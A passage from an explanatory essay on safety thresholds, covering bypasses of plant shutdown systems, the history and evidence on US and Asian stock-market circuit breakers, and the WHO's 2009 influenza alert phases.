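| Unauthorised defeat | Chernobyl's water-level trip, left at the wrong setting | An interlock that changes the setting automatically |
| Permitted bypass | Chernobyl's emergency cooling, off for 11 hours | A time limit, with a new approval if plans change |
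| Neglected maintenance | The level transmitter at Texas City | A repair before start-up, checked by someone outside the unit |
| Alarm or reading ignored by habit | The hot pipe at Three Mile Island | Mending the leak that made the reading meaningless |

### Why plants allow bypasses

Some protections can fail without anyone noticing until they are needed, and the only way to find out is to test them. Suppose a single trip channel fails silently on average once in 100,000 hours, and each test takes it out of service for four hours. If *f* is the failure rate, *T* the time between tests and *h* the length of a test, then

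share of time without protection ≈ *fT*/2 + *h*/*T*

The first term is the time the channel spends broken before a test reveals it, which averages half the interval between tests. The second is the time lost to testing. With a test every year, the plant is unprotected 4.4% of the time, nearly all of it because of hidden failures. Monthly tests cut this to 0.9%. Weekly tests raise it to 2.5% because they take the channel out of service so often. The best interval is √(2*h*/*f*), which is about 37 days here. A total ban on bypasses would therefore make this plant less safe, unless it shut down for every test.

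Shutting down a plant carries risk because the plant then has to restart. Amoco, which owned the Texas City refinery before BP, reviewed 15 years of its own records in 1996 and found incidents ten times as likely during start-up as in normal running, according to the CSB. Plants with redundant channels can avoid shutting down for tests by testing one channel at a time. At Texas City, the valves that should have isolated the level transmitter leaked, so nobody could repair it while the unit was running.

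### Controlling bypasses, and whether it works

A bypass permit usually records who asked for the bypass, who approved it, what will protect the plant in the meantime and when the bypass ends. The time limit matters because even a short bypass can make a trip much less reliable. If a trip fails once in every 100 times it is needed, bypassing it for 88 hours a year, or 1% of the time, makes it about twice as unreliable. If the trip is needed ten times as often during start-up, about nine hours of bypass then would do the same harm.

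IEC 61511, the standard for shutdown systems in process plants, became stricter about bypasses in its 2016 edition. Plants must set a maximum time for a bypass and make up for the lost protection by other means. The standard also requires regular tests of the whole safety function, from sensor to valve, and assessments by a team that includes at least one senior person from outside the design team. Some plants add interlocks, such as a single key that lets technicians bypass only one channel at a time.

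The evidence that these measures work is limited. Most of it comes from accident reports, which cover cases where controls failed and leave out the bypasses that a permit prevented or ended in time. No study has randomly assigned plants to strict or lax bypass rules. The accidents do show that such controls can be in place and still fail. Disabling the emergency cooling at Chernobyl had the required approval, Three Mile Island had lights to show that the valves were closed, and Buncefield's switch came with a padlock to stop people from leaving it disabled.

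Texas City's formal safety review before start-up required senior managers to confirm that alarms worked and that everyone who wasn't needed had left the area. For two years, the refinery had applied it to restarts after major maintenance. But the CSB found that the coordinator responsible for this unit didn't know the review applied, and that no one carried it out. The explosion killed people in and around office trailers, some as close as 121 feet to the drum. A proper review would very likely have saved them even if the tower had still overflowed.

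Controls that rely on someone remembering them are weaker than interlocks that make the unsafe state impossible, though an interlock can also be wrong and is then harder to override. IChemE suggests that plants measure their performance by tracking the percentage of running time that safety equipment spends in a failed state. BP instead tracked its injury rate, which was very low at Texas City and did not reveal the tower's broken instruments.

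## Trading halts on United States stock exchanges

US exchanges stop trading in all shares for 15 minutes when the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, falls 7% below its previous close. A 13% fall triggers another 15-minute halt, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. Traders can't switch these halts off the way plant staff switched off some reactor trips. The recurring problem has been setting the thresholds. No accident analysis shows how far a market can fall before it breaks down, so exchanges and regulators have mostly changed the thresholds after a bad day. They also let the thresholds go out of date for years.

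### The crash of 1987

On Monday 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 508 points, or 22.6%. Trading volume overwhelmed the exchanges' systems and delayed price reports. The markets came closer to breaking down on Tuesday. Heavy selling had stopped trading in many individual stocks by midday, according to *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998), a staff report by the SEC, the market regulator. Several options and futures exchanges suspended trading without coordinating, and rumours spread that some clearinghouses, which guarantee trades until both sides have paid, had failed.

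In January 1988, a presidential task force under Nicholas Brady, an investment banker, pointed out that the disorder had itself halted trading. It preferred planned halts to "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". The aim was therefore quite narrow, and when the SEC approved the first halts, it noted that they were not meant to stop prices from reaching new levels.

The task force also wanted shares and stock index futures to halt together. A future is a contract to buy or sell at a later date for a price fixed now, and an index future lets investors trade the whole market at once. Kodres explains in *Are Circuit Breakers Doing Their Job?* that the markets are connected, so halting one sends traders to the other. In 1987 many large investors used portfolio insurance, a strategy that made them sell more futures as prices fell. Later studies questioned how much this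 contributed to the crash, but the argument for halting both markets doesn't depend on it.

### How fixed points went out of date

In October 1988 the exchanges agreed to halt trading for one hour if the Dow fell 250 points (then 12%) in a day, and for two hours if it fell 400 points (then 19%). The officials who had proposed these thresholds expected to review them every quarter and keep them near 12% and 20%, according to the President's Working Group on Financial Markets (1998).

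The triggers stayed at 250 and 400 points for more than eight years. The percentage fall needed to reach a points trigger is

points ÷ index level × 100

so with the Dow at 2,100 a 250-point trigger means a fall of about 12%, and with the Dow at 6,000 it means about 4%. By July 1996 the two triggers stood for falls of 4.5% and 7%. That autumn the lower one was down to 4.1%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Urges Markets to Ease Circuit Breakers*. Reactor engineers test for a similar kind of drift, except that here the setting stayed put and the market moved.

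By 1995 regulators were worried that the rules no longer suited the market, and early in 1996 they began reviewing them with the exchanges. The exchanges halved the length of the halts that July and raised the triggers to 350 and 550 points early in 1997. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a review by the exchanges, the industry's self-regulator FINRA and advisers from six financial firms, gives these as falls of 5.4% and 8.5%. In percentage terms, even the new triggers were less than half as large as those of 1988.

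A smaller rule at the New York Stock Exchange shows the decay even better, because it took effect so often. This "collar" restricted index arbitrage, which is trading on price gaps between futures and the shares they track, whenever the Dow rose or fell 50 points. The exchange chose 50 points in 1988 because it was about 2.5% of the index. Its original proposal would have let it adjust the number to keep that ratio, but it never did. By early 1998, 50 points was a move of between 0.60% and 0.67%. In 1991 the collar took effect about twice a month, which the SEC considered reasonable. By the time the President's Working Group on Financial Markets reported, it was taking effect more than once per trading day on average, and the group's staff suggested that the exchange might do better to abolish it.

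### The first halts

Market-wide halts were first triggered on 27 October 1997, as turmoil in Asian markets worried investors. At 1:59 p.m. the Dow came within 7 points of the 350-point drop that would trigger a halt, then recovered about 70 points. It reached the trigger at 2:36, and trading stopped for half an hour. After trading resumed at 3:06, the Dow fell another 200 points in 24 minutes, reaching the 550-point trigger for a one-hour halt. Because the exchange closes at 4:00, trading was over for the day. The next morning the Dow fell a further 2.6% before rallying to close up 4.7%.

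Engineers would call these halts spurious trips. The 350-point fall was only 4.54%, and the Dow had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945. The SEC staff interviewed the most active firms, which all thought trading should not have stopped at that point and reported no panic selling. Most traders waited for trading to resume, and the staff judged the halt benign but of little use.

The early close did more harm. One firm lost over $1 million on an options position that it couldn't close in time, and the staff thought losses could have been severe if the early close had come on a day when many options expired. They also suspected that traders' fear of being unable to trade had sped up the last 200 points of the fall.

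If the exchanges had kept the trigger at the original 12%, trading would not have halted that day. The Dow had closed at about 7,715 on the previous trading day, so it would have had to fall 926 points to trigger a halt, and it fell 554 over the whole day.

In April 1998 the exchanges switched to percentages, with triggers at 10%, 20% and 30%. They still converted these into points, but recalculated them each quarter, so the triggers were never more than a few months out of date. They also stopped applying the 10% halt after 2:30 p.m., so that a late fall wouldn't close the market early again.

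### The flash crash

Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. on 6 May 2010, the Dow dropped about 9%, then rebounded within minutes. The drop did not trigger a market-wide halt. It stopped just short of 10%, and after 2:30 only a 20% fall would have halted trading. The exchanges had adopted that rule to prevent another false alarm like the one in 1997, but it left the last hour and a half of the day with very little protection.

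The index also gave a poor picture of the damage, because an average across large companies can fall only moderately while parts of the market have stopped working. Most securities fell less than 10% from their price at 2:40, but about 14% fell further, and some traded for a single cent.

One automatic stop did fire at about 2:45, when a system at CME, the Chicago exchange where S&P 500 futures trade, paused the main contract for five seconds after a rapid 5% fall. The market began to recover at about the same time. This suggests the pause may have helped, but the timing alone can't show that it caused the recovery.

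The SEC approved new market-wide rules in 2012. The exchanges lowered the triggers to 7%, 13% and 20%, cut the two shorter halts to 15 minutes, and allowed those halts to begin until 3:25 p.m. They also began to recalculate the triggers every day, which kept them at the set percentages as the market moved. The MWCB Working Group writes that the industry had in effect "split the difference" between thresholds that had proved too low in 1997 and too high in 2010.

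| Approved | Falls that halt trading | What prompted the change |
|---|---|---|
| October 1988 | 250 and 400 Dow points (12% and 19%) | The crash of October 1987 |
| January 1997 | 350 and 550 Dow points (5.4% and 8.5%) | The rise of the Dow, and pressure from regulators |
| April 1998 | 10%, 20% and 30% on the Dow | The halts of 27 October 1997 |
| May 2012 | 7%, 13% and 20% on the S&P 500 | The flash crash of May 2010 |

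Splitting the difference is a crude way to set a threshold, but past prices give a rough idea of how often a trigger will fire. From 1962 to early 2021, the S&P 500 fell 7% or more below the previous close on 16 days. A 7% trigger would have fired about once every four years on average, although four of those days came within a ten-day period. Past prices can't show how many of the 16 falls would have become a breakdown like the one in 1987.

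### Measuring the fall

The Dow tracks only 30 companies, which can move differently from the rest of the market. The S&P 500 is much broader, and the most heavily traded index futures and exchange-traded funds (funds whose shares trade like a stock) follow it, which makes it easier to halt all these markets together.

The MWCB Working Group considered indexes broader than the S&P 500, including the Russell 3000 and the Wilshire 5000. The S&P 500's stocks almost always open with an actual trade in the morning, whereas a broader index would include more stocks that might not be trading when its level is needed to decide whether to halt the market.

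The group also considered measuring the fall by the price of something people can buy and sell, such as the futures contract or the largest S&P 500 fund, known as SPY. These prices update continuously, but one burst of orders can distort them. On 21 December 2020, a burst of orders pushed SPY up 3.7%, from around $365 to $378.46, and back to $367.50 in less than a second, although the value of the companies had barely changed. A similar drop on a day when the market had already lost 4% would have triggered a halt for no reason. Distorting an index of 500 stocks takes far more orders. A fund can also have its own trading halted, which would freeze the measurement.

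S&P Dow Jones Indices recalculates the S&P 500 every second. The exchange operator Cboe sends out the figure from two data centres and keeps a third feed for emergencies. A processor shared by the exchanges reads all three feeds and compares the index with the day's trigger levels. If the index reaches one of these levels, the processor sends an alert, and each stock's main exchange then orders the halt for that stock.

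The index company runs its calculation separately in New Jersey, Chicago and London and checks that the results agree. This protects well against a power cut or a broken line, but less well against a common-cause failure, such as a mistake in the company's method, which could affect all three sites. The MWCB Working Group called the lack of an independent backup "a single point of failure", and the company said it intended to have a separate organisation calculate the index as well. The NRC's failure-to-scram rule also relies on the idea of an independent backup.

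The exchanges rehearse the halts four times a year. Each exchange must take part in at least two rehearsals, and since 2018 the New York Stock Exchange has also required some of its member firms to join one. While preparing in 2019 to practise reopening after a 20% fall, the exchanges discovered that they planned to reopen in different ways and that one of the shared processors would have rejected some of the day's closing prices. They fixed both problems in March 2020, the month the halts were next triggered.

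### The four halts of March 2020

The S&P 500 fell 7% on four days in March 2020 as Covid-19 spread and large parts of the economy shut down. On all four days, the index kept falling after trading resumed, but it never reached the 13% trigger.

| Date | Time of halt | Largest fall that day | Fall at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9.6% | 9.5% |
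| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | 12.2% | 12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | 9.8% | 5.2% |

On 16 March the halt came one second after the market opened, before most stocks in the S&P 500 had completed their opening auctions.

Futures trade through the night, but to protect the futures market, CME did not let them fall more than 5% before the stock market opened. They hit that limit before the halts of 9, 12 and 16 March. Traders knew that a large fall in shares was coming, but they could not tell from the futures price whether shares would open down 6% or 12%. The limit had removed the best early indication of how the stock market would open. CME widened the limit to 7% that October.

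The links between markets also had a manual step, because CME didn't receive the stock exchanges' automatic halt messages. Its staff joined a conference call that the New York Stock Exchange opened whenever a halt looked likely, and stopped futures trading by hand when they heard that the index had crossed the halt threshold. This took about a minute each time. Roughly 4,400 contracts were traded during these delays, and CME let those trades stand. The options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that reached the public record after the halts.

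The one-minute delay was short compared with the hours of disorder in 1987 and did no obvious damage, but it left open a market that the Brady task force had wanted to halt at the same time as shares. The MWCB Working Group made four recommendations, including an independent calculation of the index and wider participation in rehearsals, but did not recommend automating CME's halt.

### Whether the halts calmed the market

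The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. The group had good evidence that the halts worked mechanically. The exchanges promptly stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities on all four days, and every S&P 500 stock was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt.

The evidence that halts calm the market is much weaker. The group measured how much quoted prices moved from one second to the next, and compared the four days with halts to January 2020 and to other days between 24 February and 1 May. Volatility was unusually high on those four days and subsided soon after trading resumed. But the group had no equally bad days without halts for comparison. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, and the group notes that the first 15 minutes are often the most volatile of the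 day, so prices would probably have settled somewhat without a halt.

The closest thing to a comparison is 11 March, when the S&P 500 was down by as much as 6.07% and then stopped falling without a halt. One day proves little, but it shows that a large fall could end without a halt that month.

The group also overstated its result. It concluded that volatility had settled near January 2020 levels. In its own analysis, this was roughly true of exchange-traded products, but ordinary shares settled at the higher level typical of spring 2020.

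The group's membership is another reason for caution. The exchanges were assessing a system that they had designed and ran themselves. None of the named advisers was an independent researcher. They came from large investors and traders: BlackRock, Citadel Securities, Hudson River Trading, Jane Street, Morgan Stanley and Virtu. The advisers weren't necessarily biased in favour of halts, since traders often dislike them. In 1997 many traders had told the SEC that halts were counterproductive.

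Kodres, writing in 2020 for a finance centre at MIT, thought that the halts had slowed the fall in prices without fully stopping it, but noted that it was hard to say what would have happened without them. Her case for keeping them depends less on calming the market than on giving the exchanges' systems time to catch up and clearinghouses time to check that their members can pay. Those benefits are closer to what the Brady task force wanted, and they would be worth having even if prices fell just as far. In March 2020 the systems kept up, so the halts had no breakdown to prevent.

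The working group recommended no change to the triggers. An earlier task force of exchanges, regulators and trading firms had also kept them, after considering whether to ignore falls before 9:45 a.m. or use a higher threshold for the first few minutes. Some of its members had questioned the halt of 9 March because it came so early in the day, but they changed their minds as they got used to the procedure. The task force valued a simple rule that everyone already knew. That is a reasonable argument for keeping a threshold, but it would apply almost equally well to a threshold of 6% or 8%.

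### Price bands for single stocks

A market-wide halt does not protect a stock that collapses on its own, as many did in the flash crash, so the exchanges adopted a second system, called limit up-limit down. It forbids trades in a stock outside a band around its recent price. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the stock's main exchange must pause trading in it. The band prevents trades at abnormal prices, but the price can still move further after the pause if the stock's value has really changed.

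The two systems could interfere with each other, because a paused stock has no fresh price for the index to use. This hardly mattered in March 2020, when only three S&P 500 stocks were paused before the halt on 9 March, one before the halt on 18 March, and none before the other two. In a crash that began with hundreds of paused stocks, the index would include many more out-of-date prices.

Price bands for overnight trading are new. Hürriyet Daily News' *US stock markets launch overnight trading* (2026) reports that several exchanges began trading from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. on 6 December 2026. Private venues already offered overnight trading, but it made up only 0.8% of all trading in that year's second quarter. With so few buyers and sellers, a single large order can move a price a long way.

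The exchanges' temporary rule sets a floor and a ceiling for each stock before the session starts. The floor is 20% below the lower of two prices, the official close and the last trade as of 7:45 p.m., and the ceiling is 20% above the higher one. If a stock closes at $100 and its last trade as of 7:45 is at $110, it can trade between $80 and $132 that night.

Low-priced stocks have wider limits relative to their price. If a stock closed at $1 or more, each limit must be at least $3 away from its reference price, so a stock that stays at $10 can trade between $7 and $13. For a stock below $3, the lower limit is below zero and therefore has no effect.

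Stocks are not paused automatically at night. In Nasdaq's *Twenty-Seventh Amendment of the Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility* (2026), the exchanges explain that they expect too few traders overnight for the auction that normally follows a pause. A stock that reaches its limit can keep trading inside the band, although its main exchange may decide to halt it until the session ends.

They say they copied the 20% from the private venues because no national exchange had traded overnight and there was little data. To estimate the effect, they looked at trades on one of those venues, Blue Ocean, and found that the bands would affect about one security a day and less than 0.1% of volume.

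The exchanges acknowledge an obvious weakness in that estimate. Blue Ocean already rejects orders more than 20% away from a reference price, so its trades can't include any that a 20% band would block. The exchanges instead counted trades more than 18% away from it, assuming that if many orders went past the limit, many others would come close to it. That assumption is plausible when a price moves gradually, but much less so for mistyped orders, which can miss the right price by any amount.

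The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) accepts the bands as a first step. In 2027 the exchanges will study how often prices reach the bands, what causes halts, and whether the bands block legitimate trades. They expect to replace the fixed bands with ones that move during the night, possibly at lower percentages and with different settings for different groups of stocks.

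The temporary bands will stay in force until a replacement takes effect. In 1988, officials also planned to revisit their thresholds regularly, but the exchanges took more than eight years to change them. This time the exchanges expect to report on the bands every quarter and aim to propose new ones in time for them to take effect by the last quarter of 2027.

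## Whether a coming trading halt speeds the fall: China and South Korea

Traders can see a trading halt coming and may want to sell before it arrives. If enough of them do, the rule steepens the fall it is meant to interrupt, which economists call the magnet effect. Neutrons, by contrast, don't speed up because a reactor is getting close to its trip setpoint. Although the magnet effect is easy to explain, it is surprisingly hard to demonstrate.

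### How the effect would work

Suppose an index is down 4%, trading halts at 5%, and an investor needs to sell some shares today to repay a loan. Without the rule she could sell gradually and hope for a better price. With it, she may be locked in before she has finished. Let *q* be the chance that the halt comes first, *C* the cost to her of being locked in, and *d* what she loses by selling in a hurry. She should sell at once when

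*qC* > *d*

If being locked in would cost her 1% of her holding and hurrying costs 0.3%, she hurries once *q*, the chance of a halt, passes 30%. Her sale pushes the index down a little, which raises *q* for everyone else and gives some of them a reason to hurry too. Buyers add to the fall by offering less, because anyone who buys with the index down 4.8% may also be stuck.

A longer halt gives investors more reason to sell early. If trading would stop for the rest of the day and being locked in would cost 3%, the same investor hurries to sell once the chance of a halt passes 10%.

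The loop doesn't have to start. If enough buyers think shares are cheap, they absorb the early sales and the index stays away from the threshold. Some sellers may also prefer to wait for the pause and trade when prices are clearer.

### China's two closures in four days

China's trading-halt rule came into force on 1 January 2016. *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020), a working paper from the EU's securities regulator, describes its two thresholds. A 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, paused trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day.

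The index reached both thresholds on Monday 4 January, the first trading day under the rule. It reached both again on Thursday 7 January, within about half an hour of the opening. Regulators suspended the rule from the next day.

On both days the market closed within minutes of reopening after the pause. The narrow gap between the thresholds was probably a major cause. When trading resumed, the index needed to fall only 2 more percentage points to halt trading until the next morning, and traders had just had 15 minutes to consider this. Both *q* and *C* were therefore high. In the United States the index has to fall another 6 percentage points after the first halt, and the next halt lasts only 15 minutes.

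Two days of closures are too few to prove that the rule caused them. Guillaumie and colleagues describe a rush to sell as a potential explanation, and they note that the market was already under stress when the rule began. The market might have fallen 7% anyway. But the rule closed the market on half the days it was in force, so it was a bad rule for that market whether or not it sped up the fall.

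### A model of the rush to sell

Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, and three co-authors modelled the effect in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*. According to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, they compared the same market with and without a halt to isolate the halt's effect.

Investors in the model adjust their holdings as news arrives, and they know that a halt would stop them from doing so. Being stuck with shares is riskier when their value is very uncertain. As the halt approaches, investors therefore want to hold less, even if nobody panics, and the price has to drop until others are willing to buy the shares.

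The model predicts that a circuit breaker generally lowers share prices. Close to the threshold, volatility rises sharply and large falls become more likely relative to large rises. The chance of a halt then grows faster and faster as the index falls.

Chen and his co-authors checked this against individual trades in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. As the market neared the closest threshold, volatility rose at an accelerating rate, prices became more likely to fall than rise, and trading volume increased, broadly as the model predicted.

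This is suggestive, but an index that is down 6% has fallen sharply as well as come close to a 7% halt. Sharp falls bring volatile prices and heavy trading even in markets without halts. A cleaner test would compare equally large falls before and after 3:25 p.m., when the 7% halt stops applying. But there are few such falls to compare, because the index reached the threshold on only four days in those years.

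The model also can't show whether halts are worth having, because it measures the selling pressure they create but not the value of the time they give exchanges and clearinghouses to catch up. Chen says that working out the best design would take "quite a bit more work".

### Evidence against a strong effect

March 2020 is a poor test of the magnet effect because three of the four US halts came within minutes of the opening. Only the halt on 18 March came late enough for traders to spend a long time watching the market fall towards the threshold.

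In the exchanges' own review, the MWCB Working Group measured how many shares traders were offering to buy or sell at the best available prices between 12:50 and 12:55 p.m. that day, just before the halt at 12:56. In most groups of securities, the number was close to its level in January 2020, before the turmoil. It should have shrunk if buyers had been pulling back as the market neared the threshold. The group also described the fall as gradual. This is decent evidence against a strong magnet effect, but it comes from one afternoon.

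The aftermath of the other three halts is harder to interpret. More stocks hit the upper limit of their individual price bands than the lower one, so many prices rebounded. This could have happened because fear of the halt had pushed prices too low, or because the pause gave buyers time to arrive.

The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade group, studied the same four halts using high-frequency data on trades and quotes for stocks just inside and just outside the S&P 500. Selling pressure eased after trading resumed, and prices became more informative. Just before the halts, traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading rather than rush to sell.

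The federation has an interest in showing that halts work. The halts stopped trading in both groups of stocks, so its study can compare trading before and after them but has no comparison group that kept trading. Markets often calm down after their worst moments even without a halt. The finding about the period just before the halts is more useful, although it doesn't rule out every way a coming halt could speed the fall. If buyers are among those holding back, prices can fall quickly without much selling.

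Chen also looked at March 2020 and saw no obvious signs of malfunction as the market neared the threshold. He concluded that the market would probably have been fine without the halts. An orderly market near the threshold is evidence against a strong magnet effect, but it also weakens the case for halting trading.

In the European paper, which has by far the largest sample, Guillaumie and colleagues examined halts in 10,000 financial instruments on EU trading venues between April and December 2016. Volatility was significantly lower after a halt, although the gap between buying and selling prices widened. They studied what happens during and after halts, so their results offer little evidence about the period before one. The halts also applied to single instruments. An investor who can't sell one share can often raise money by selling another, and so has less reason to rush than someone facing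 a closure of the whole market.

The European data do show that a halt on a share's main exchange affects trading elsewhere. Smaller venues could keep trading the share, but activity on them fell drastically while investors waited for the main exchange to set a new price. The paper calls this a "hidden" circuit breaker.

Keeping the threshold secret might reduce the magnet effect, since traders can't rush to trade ahead of a threshold they don't know. But buyers may stay away because they don't know when trading will stop or for how long. Guillaumie and colleagues found no clear evidence on whether disclosure helps or harms stability.

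### South Korea in 2026

South Korea's thresholds are much further apart than China's were. If the main index, the KOSPI, stays at least 8% below its previous close for one minute, the exchange halts trading for 20 minutes and then collects orders for 10 more before setting a single price. A 15% fall brings another halt of the same length, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. To trigger the second or third stage, the index must also be at least 1% below its level when the previous stage was triggered.

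Only the 8% stage has ever fired, according to *8% 급락하면 나타나는 ‘서킷브레이커’, 15% 폭락하면?* (송, 2026). The halt on 6 November was the KOSPI's eleventh of 2026 and its seventeenth ever. The smaller KOSDAQ market had five in 2026, so half of the 32 halts in the two markets since 2000 came that year.

The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) gives a count one lower, calling the November halt the tenth. The difference probably dates from July, when The Korea Times called the halt on the 29th the year's eighth. The halt on 13 July was the seventh and another followed on the 28th, which would make the one on the 29th the ninth.

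The index did not behave the same way each time trading resumed:

| Date | Time of halt | KOSPI's fall at the halt | Fall at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 June | 2:33 p.m. | Over 8% | 9.99% |
| 15 October | 12:38 p.m. | 8.00% | 7.57% |
| 6 November | 9:03 a.m. | 8.52% | 6.02% |

The June figures come from 이데일리's *코스피, 사이드카 이어 서킷브레이커까지…8% 급락에 거래 일시중단* (2026). 파이낸셜뉴스's *66개종목 연중 최저가·코스피 이틀간 11% 폭락…숫자로 본 증시급락(종합)* (2026) reports that the index fell as far as 8.78% on 6 November before recovering part of the loss. Unlike in China, the first halt did not lead straight to the next one in any of these cases. The wide gap may be the reason, but the two markets differ in too many other ways to be sure.

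South Korea also has a milder stop called a sidecar. If KOSPI 200 futures move 5% and stay there for a minute, the exchange suspends program trading (computer-generated orders, often for many shares at once) for five minutes. Ordinary orders continue. Im (2026) reports in *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?* that the KOSPI had 49 sidecars in 2026 by late September, compared with 26 in 2008, during the global financial crisis.

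Critics quoted in *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (Lee, 2026) make the magnet argument about sidecars. They say traders may rush to place orders before the suspension, and orders that build up during it may arrive all at once afterwards. On 28 and 29 July, a sidecar took effect first and the index went on to fall 8%. This fits the argument but is weak evidence for it, because an 8% fall will usually trigger the sidecar's 5% rule on the way.

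Forced selling can also speed up a fall, whether or not a halt is approaching. Funds designed to return double the daily return of a single stock had recently gone on sale in South Korea. Suppose such a fund has 100 million won of investors' money and holds a position of 200 million. If the stock falls 8%, the position is worth 184 million and the investors' money shrinks to 84 million. To get back to double, the fund has to cut its position to 168 million by selling 16 million won of stock into a falling market. Brokers also sell the shares of customers who bought with borrowed money, once the shares are worth too little to cover the loan.

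Korean officials focused on this kind of selling. In mid-July they announced curbs on the single-stock funds, including a minimum deposit of 30 million won in cash. The halts of 28 and 29 July came before the curbs took effect, and the heads of the financial authorities called another meeting, according to 이데일리's *이틀 연속 서킷브레이커에 F4 긴급 소집…증시 변동성 대응 논의* (2026). The financial regulator's chairman called an emergency meeting after the October halts. On 6 November the government waived for three months brokers' duty to enforce collateral ratios on share loans, according to 송's *증시 급락에 과도한 반대매매 막는다…“신용융자 담보비율 의무 3개월 면제”* (2026). None of these measures changed the thresholds of 8%, 15% and 20%, which date from June 2015.

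### What a frequent trigger means

The KOSPI had six halts between 2000 and 2025 and then eleven in just over ten months. The old US triggers were set in points, but South Korea's are percentages, so a rise in the index can't have caused the increase.

A rise in volatility can make large falls much more common. If the index's daily moves follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1%, an 8% fall is eight standard deviations and should almost never happen. If the standard deviation rises to 4%, an 8% fall is only two, and falls at least that large should come on about 2.3% of days, or about six times in a year of 250 trading days. Real markets have more extreme days than a bell curve predicts. *금융위기보다 더 흔들린 증시…사이드카 '역대 최다' 무슨 일* (최, 2026) reports that by 1 July Korean market volatility was at its highest since the global financial crisis.

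The index had also become a narrower measure of the market. Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, both chipmakers, made up 57% of the KOSPI's value in late June. At that weight, a 10% fall in both lowers the index by 5.7% even if no other share moves, so a halt can stop trading in hundreds of companies because of trouble at two. That would be a fault in what the trigger measures, and changing the threshold wouldn't properly fix it. But it can't be the whole explanation, because 760 KOSPI stocks fell on 6 November and only 131 rose.

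So the large number of halts in 2026 seems mainly due to a volatile market. The 8% threshold may still be too low for such a market. Chen argues that thresholds should be wider where share values are more uncertain, because a tight threshold more often interrupts normal trading and sets off the rush to sell. He also argues that regulators should look for direct signs of disorderly trading rather than rely on the price level alone. Guillaumie and colleagues add that halts work better against swings caused by uninformed trading than against swings caused by real news, which prices have to absorb eventually. The November fall followed real news, a rout in US technology shares over fears of tighter rules for data centres.

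Widening the threshold whenever volatility rises would allow a larger fall before trading stops, just as the market becomes more dangerous. If the halt is meant to keep exchanges and clearinghouses working, the threshold should depend on how large and fast a fall they can handle, and a volatile year doesn't increase that capacity.

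## Epidemic alert levels

A trading halt responds to a fall in prices, which is what exchanges worry about. The influenza scale that the World Health Organization (WHO) used in 2009 matched the danger less well, because it measured how far a new virus had spread, not how ill it made people. Governments had tied emergency plans and vaccine contracts to the top level, mostly with a much deadlier virus in mind.

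### The six influenza phases

WHO introduced its phases in 1999 and revised them in 2005 and 2009. WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), the report of a review committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg, sets out the 2009 version:

| Phase | What had to be true | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No animal influenza virus is known to have infected people | Prepare and rehearse plans |
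| 2 | An animal virus has infected people | The same |
| 3 | A virus causes scattered cases or small clusters, without sustained outbreaks | The same |
| 4 | The virus spreads between people well enough to sustain outbreaks in a community | Try to contain it at its source |
| 5 | Two countries in one WHO region have sustained outbreaks | Affected countries carry out their pandemic plans, and others get ready |
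| 6 | A country in another region has them too | The same |

The six phases led to only three kinds of response, and the committee called the structure needlessly complex. The criteria also depended on WHO's regional boundaries. Outbreaks in Mexico, the United States and Canada amounted to Phase 5 because all three countries are in one region, but an additional outbreak in Spain would raise the level to Phase 6.

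The response planned for Phase 4 was to contain a new virus with antiviral drugs, quarantine and border controls. Mathematical models suggested that health workers would have at most three weeks to do this, so the plan depended on a very early warning. When WHO declared Phase 4 on 27 April 2009, the new H1N1 (swine flu) virus had already reached Europe, and WHO's advisers considered containment impossible.

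### What the top phase set off

WHO recommended much the same response in Phases 5 and 6, but some vaccine contracts would take effect only when it declared Phase 6. The UK had signed such contracts with GlaxoSmithKline and Baxter Healthcare in July 2007. According to Hine (2010), *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic*, an independent review for the UK's four governments, ministers could then buy between 30 million and 132 million doses, the larger number being enough to give everyone two. The contracts initially had no break clauses.

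Phase 6 was a poor trigger for ordering vaccine, because a vaccine takes four to six months to make once scientists have isolated the virus. In early May 2009 nobody knew when WHO would declare Phase 6, so the UK's scientific advisers recommended ordering as soon as possible. On 15 May, almost four weeks before the declaration, the government announced agreements for up to 90 million doses. Officials had also acted before a lower trigger, Phase 4. Planners had expected that phase to activate the government's crisis committee, but according to the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, officials met on 26 April, a day before WHO declared it.

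The illness turned out to be mild for most people, and trials showed in October that one dose of vaccine was enough. Williams reports in Public Finance that the government had ordered 132 million doses. The government had negotiated a break clause with Baxter during the outbreak and used it, but GlaxoSmithKline's contract still had none. The Independent's *Swine flu outbreak cost UK £1.2bn* reports that about 4.88 million people in England's priority groups received a dose and just over 20 million doses remained.

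Hine still judged the preparations good value, because vaccination is cheap compared with the lives it could save. On that view, it was worth risking leftover vaccine from a false alarm. But the plans had no good way to scale back the response once the danger looked smaller. The UK's Health Protection Agency found that planners had not developed triggers for stopping actions and had paid too little attention to severity. CIDRAP's *UK pandemic review cites lessons learned for future planning* reports that Hine's review also asked officials to look for more flexible triggers than the WHO and UK alert levels.

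### The dispute over the 2009 declaration

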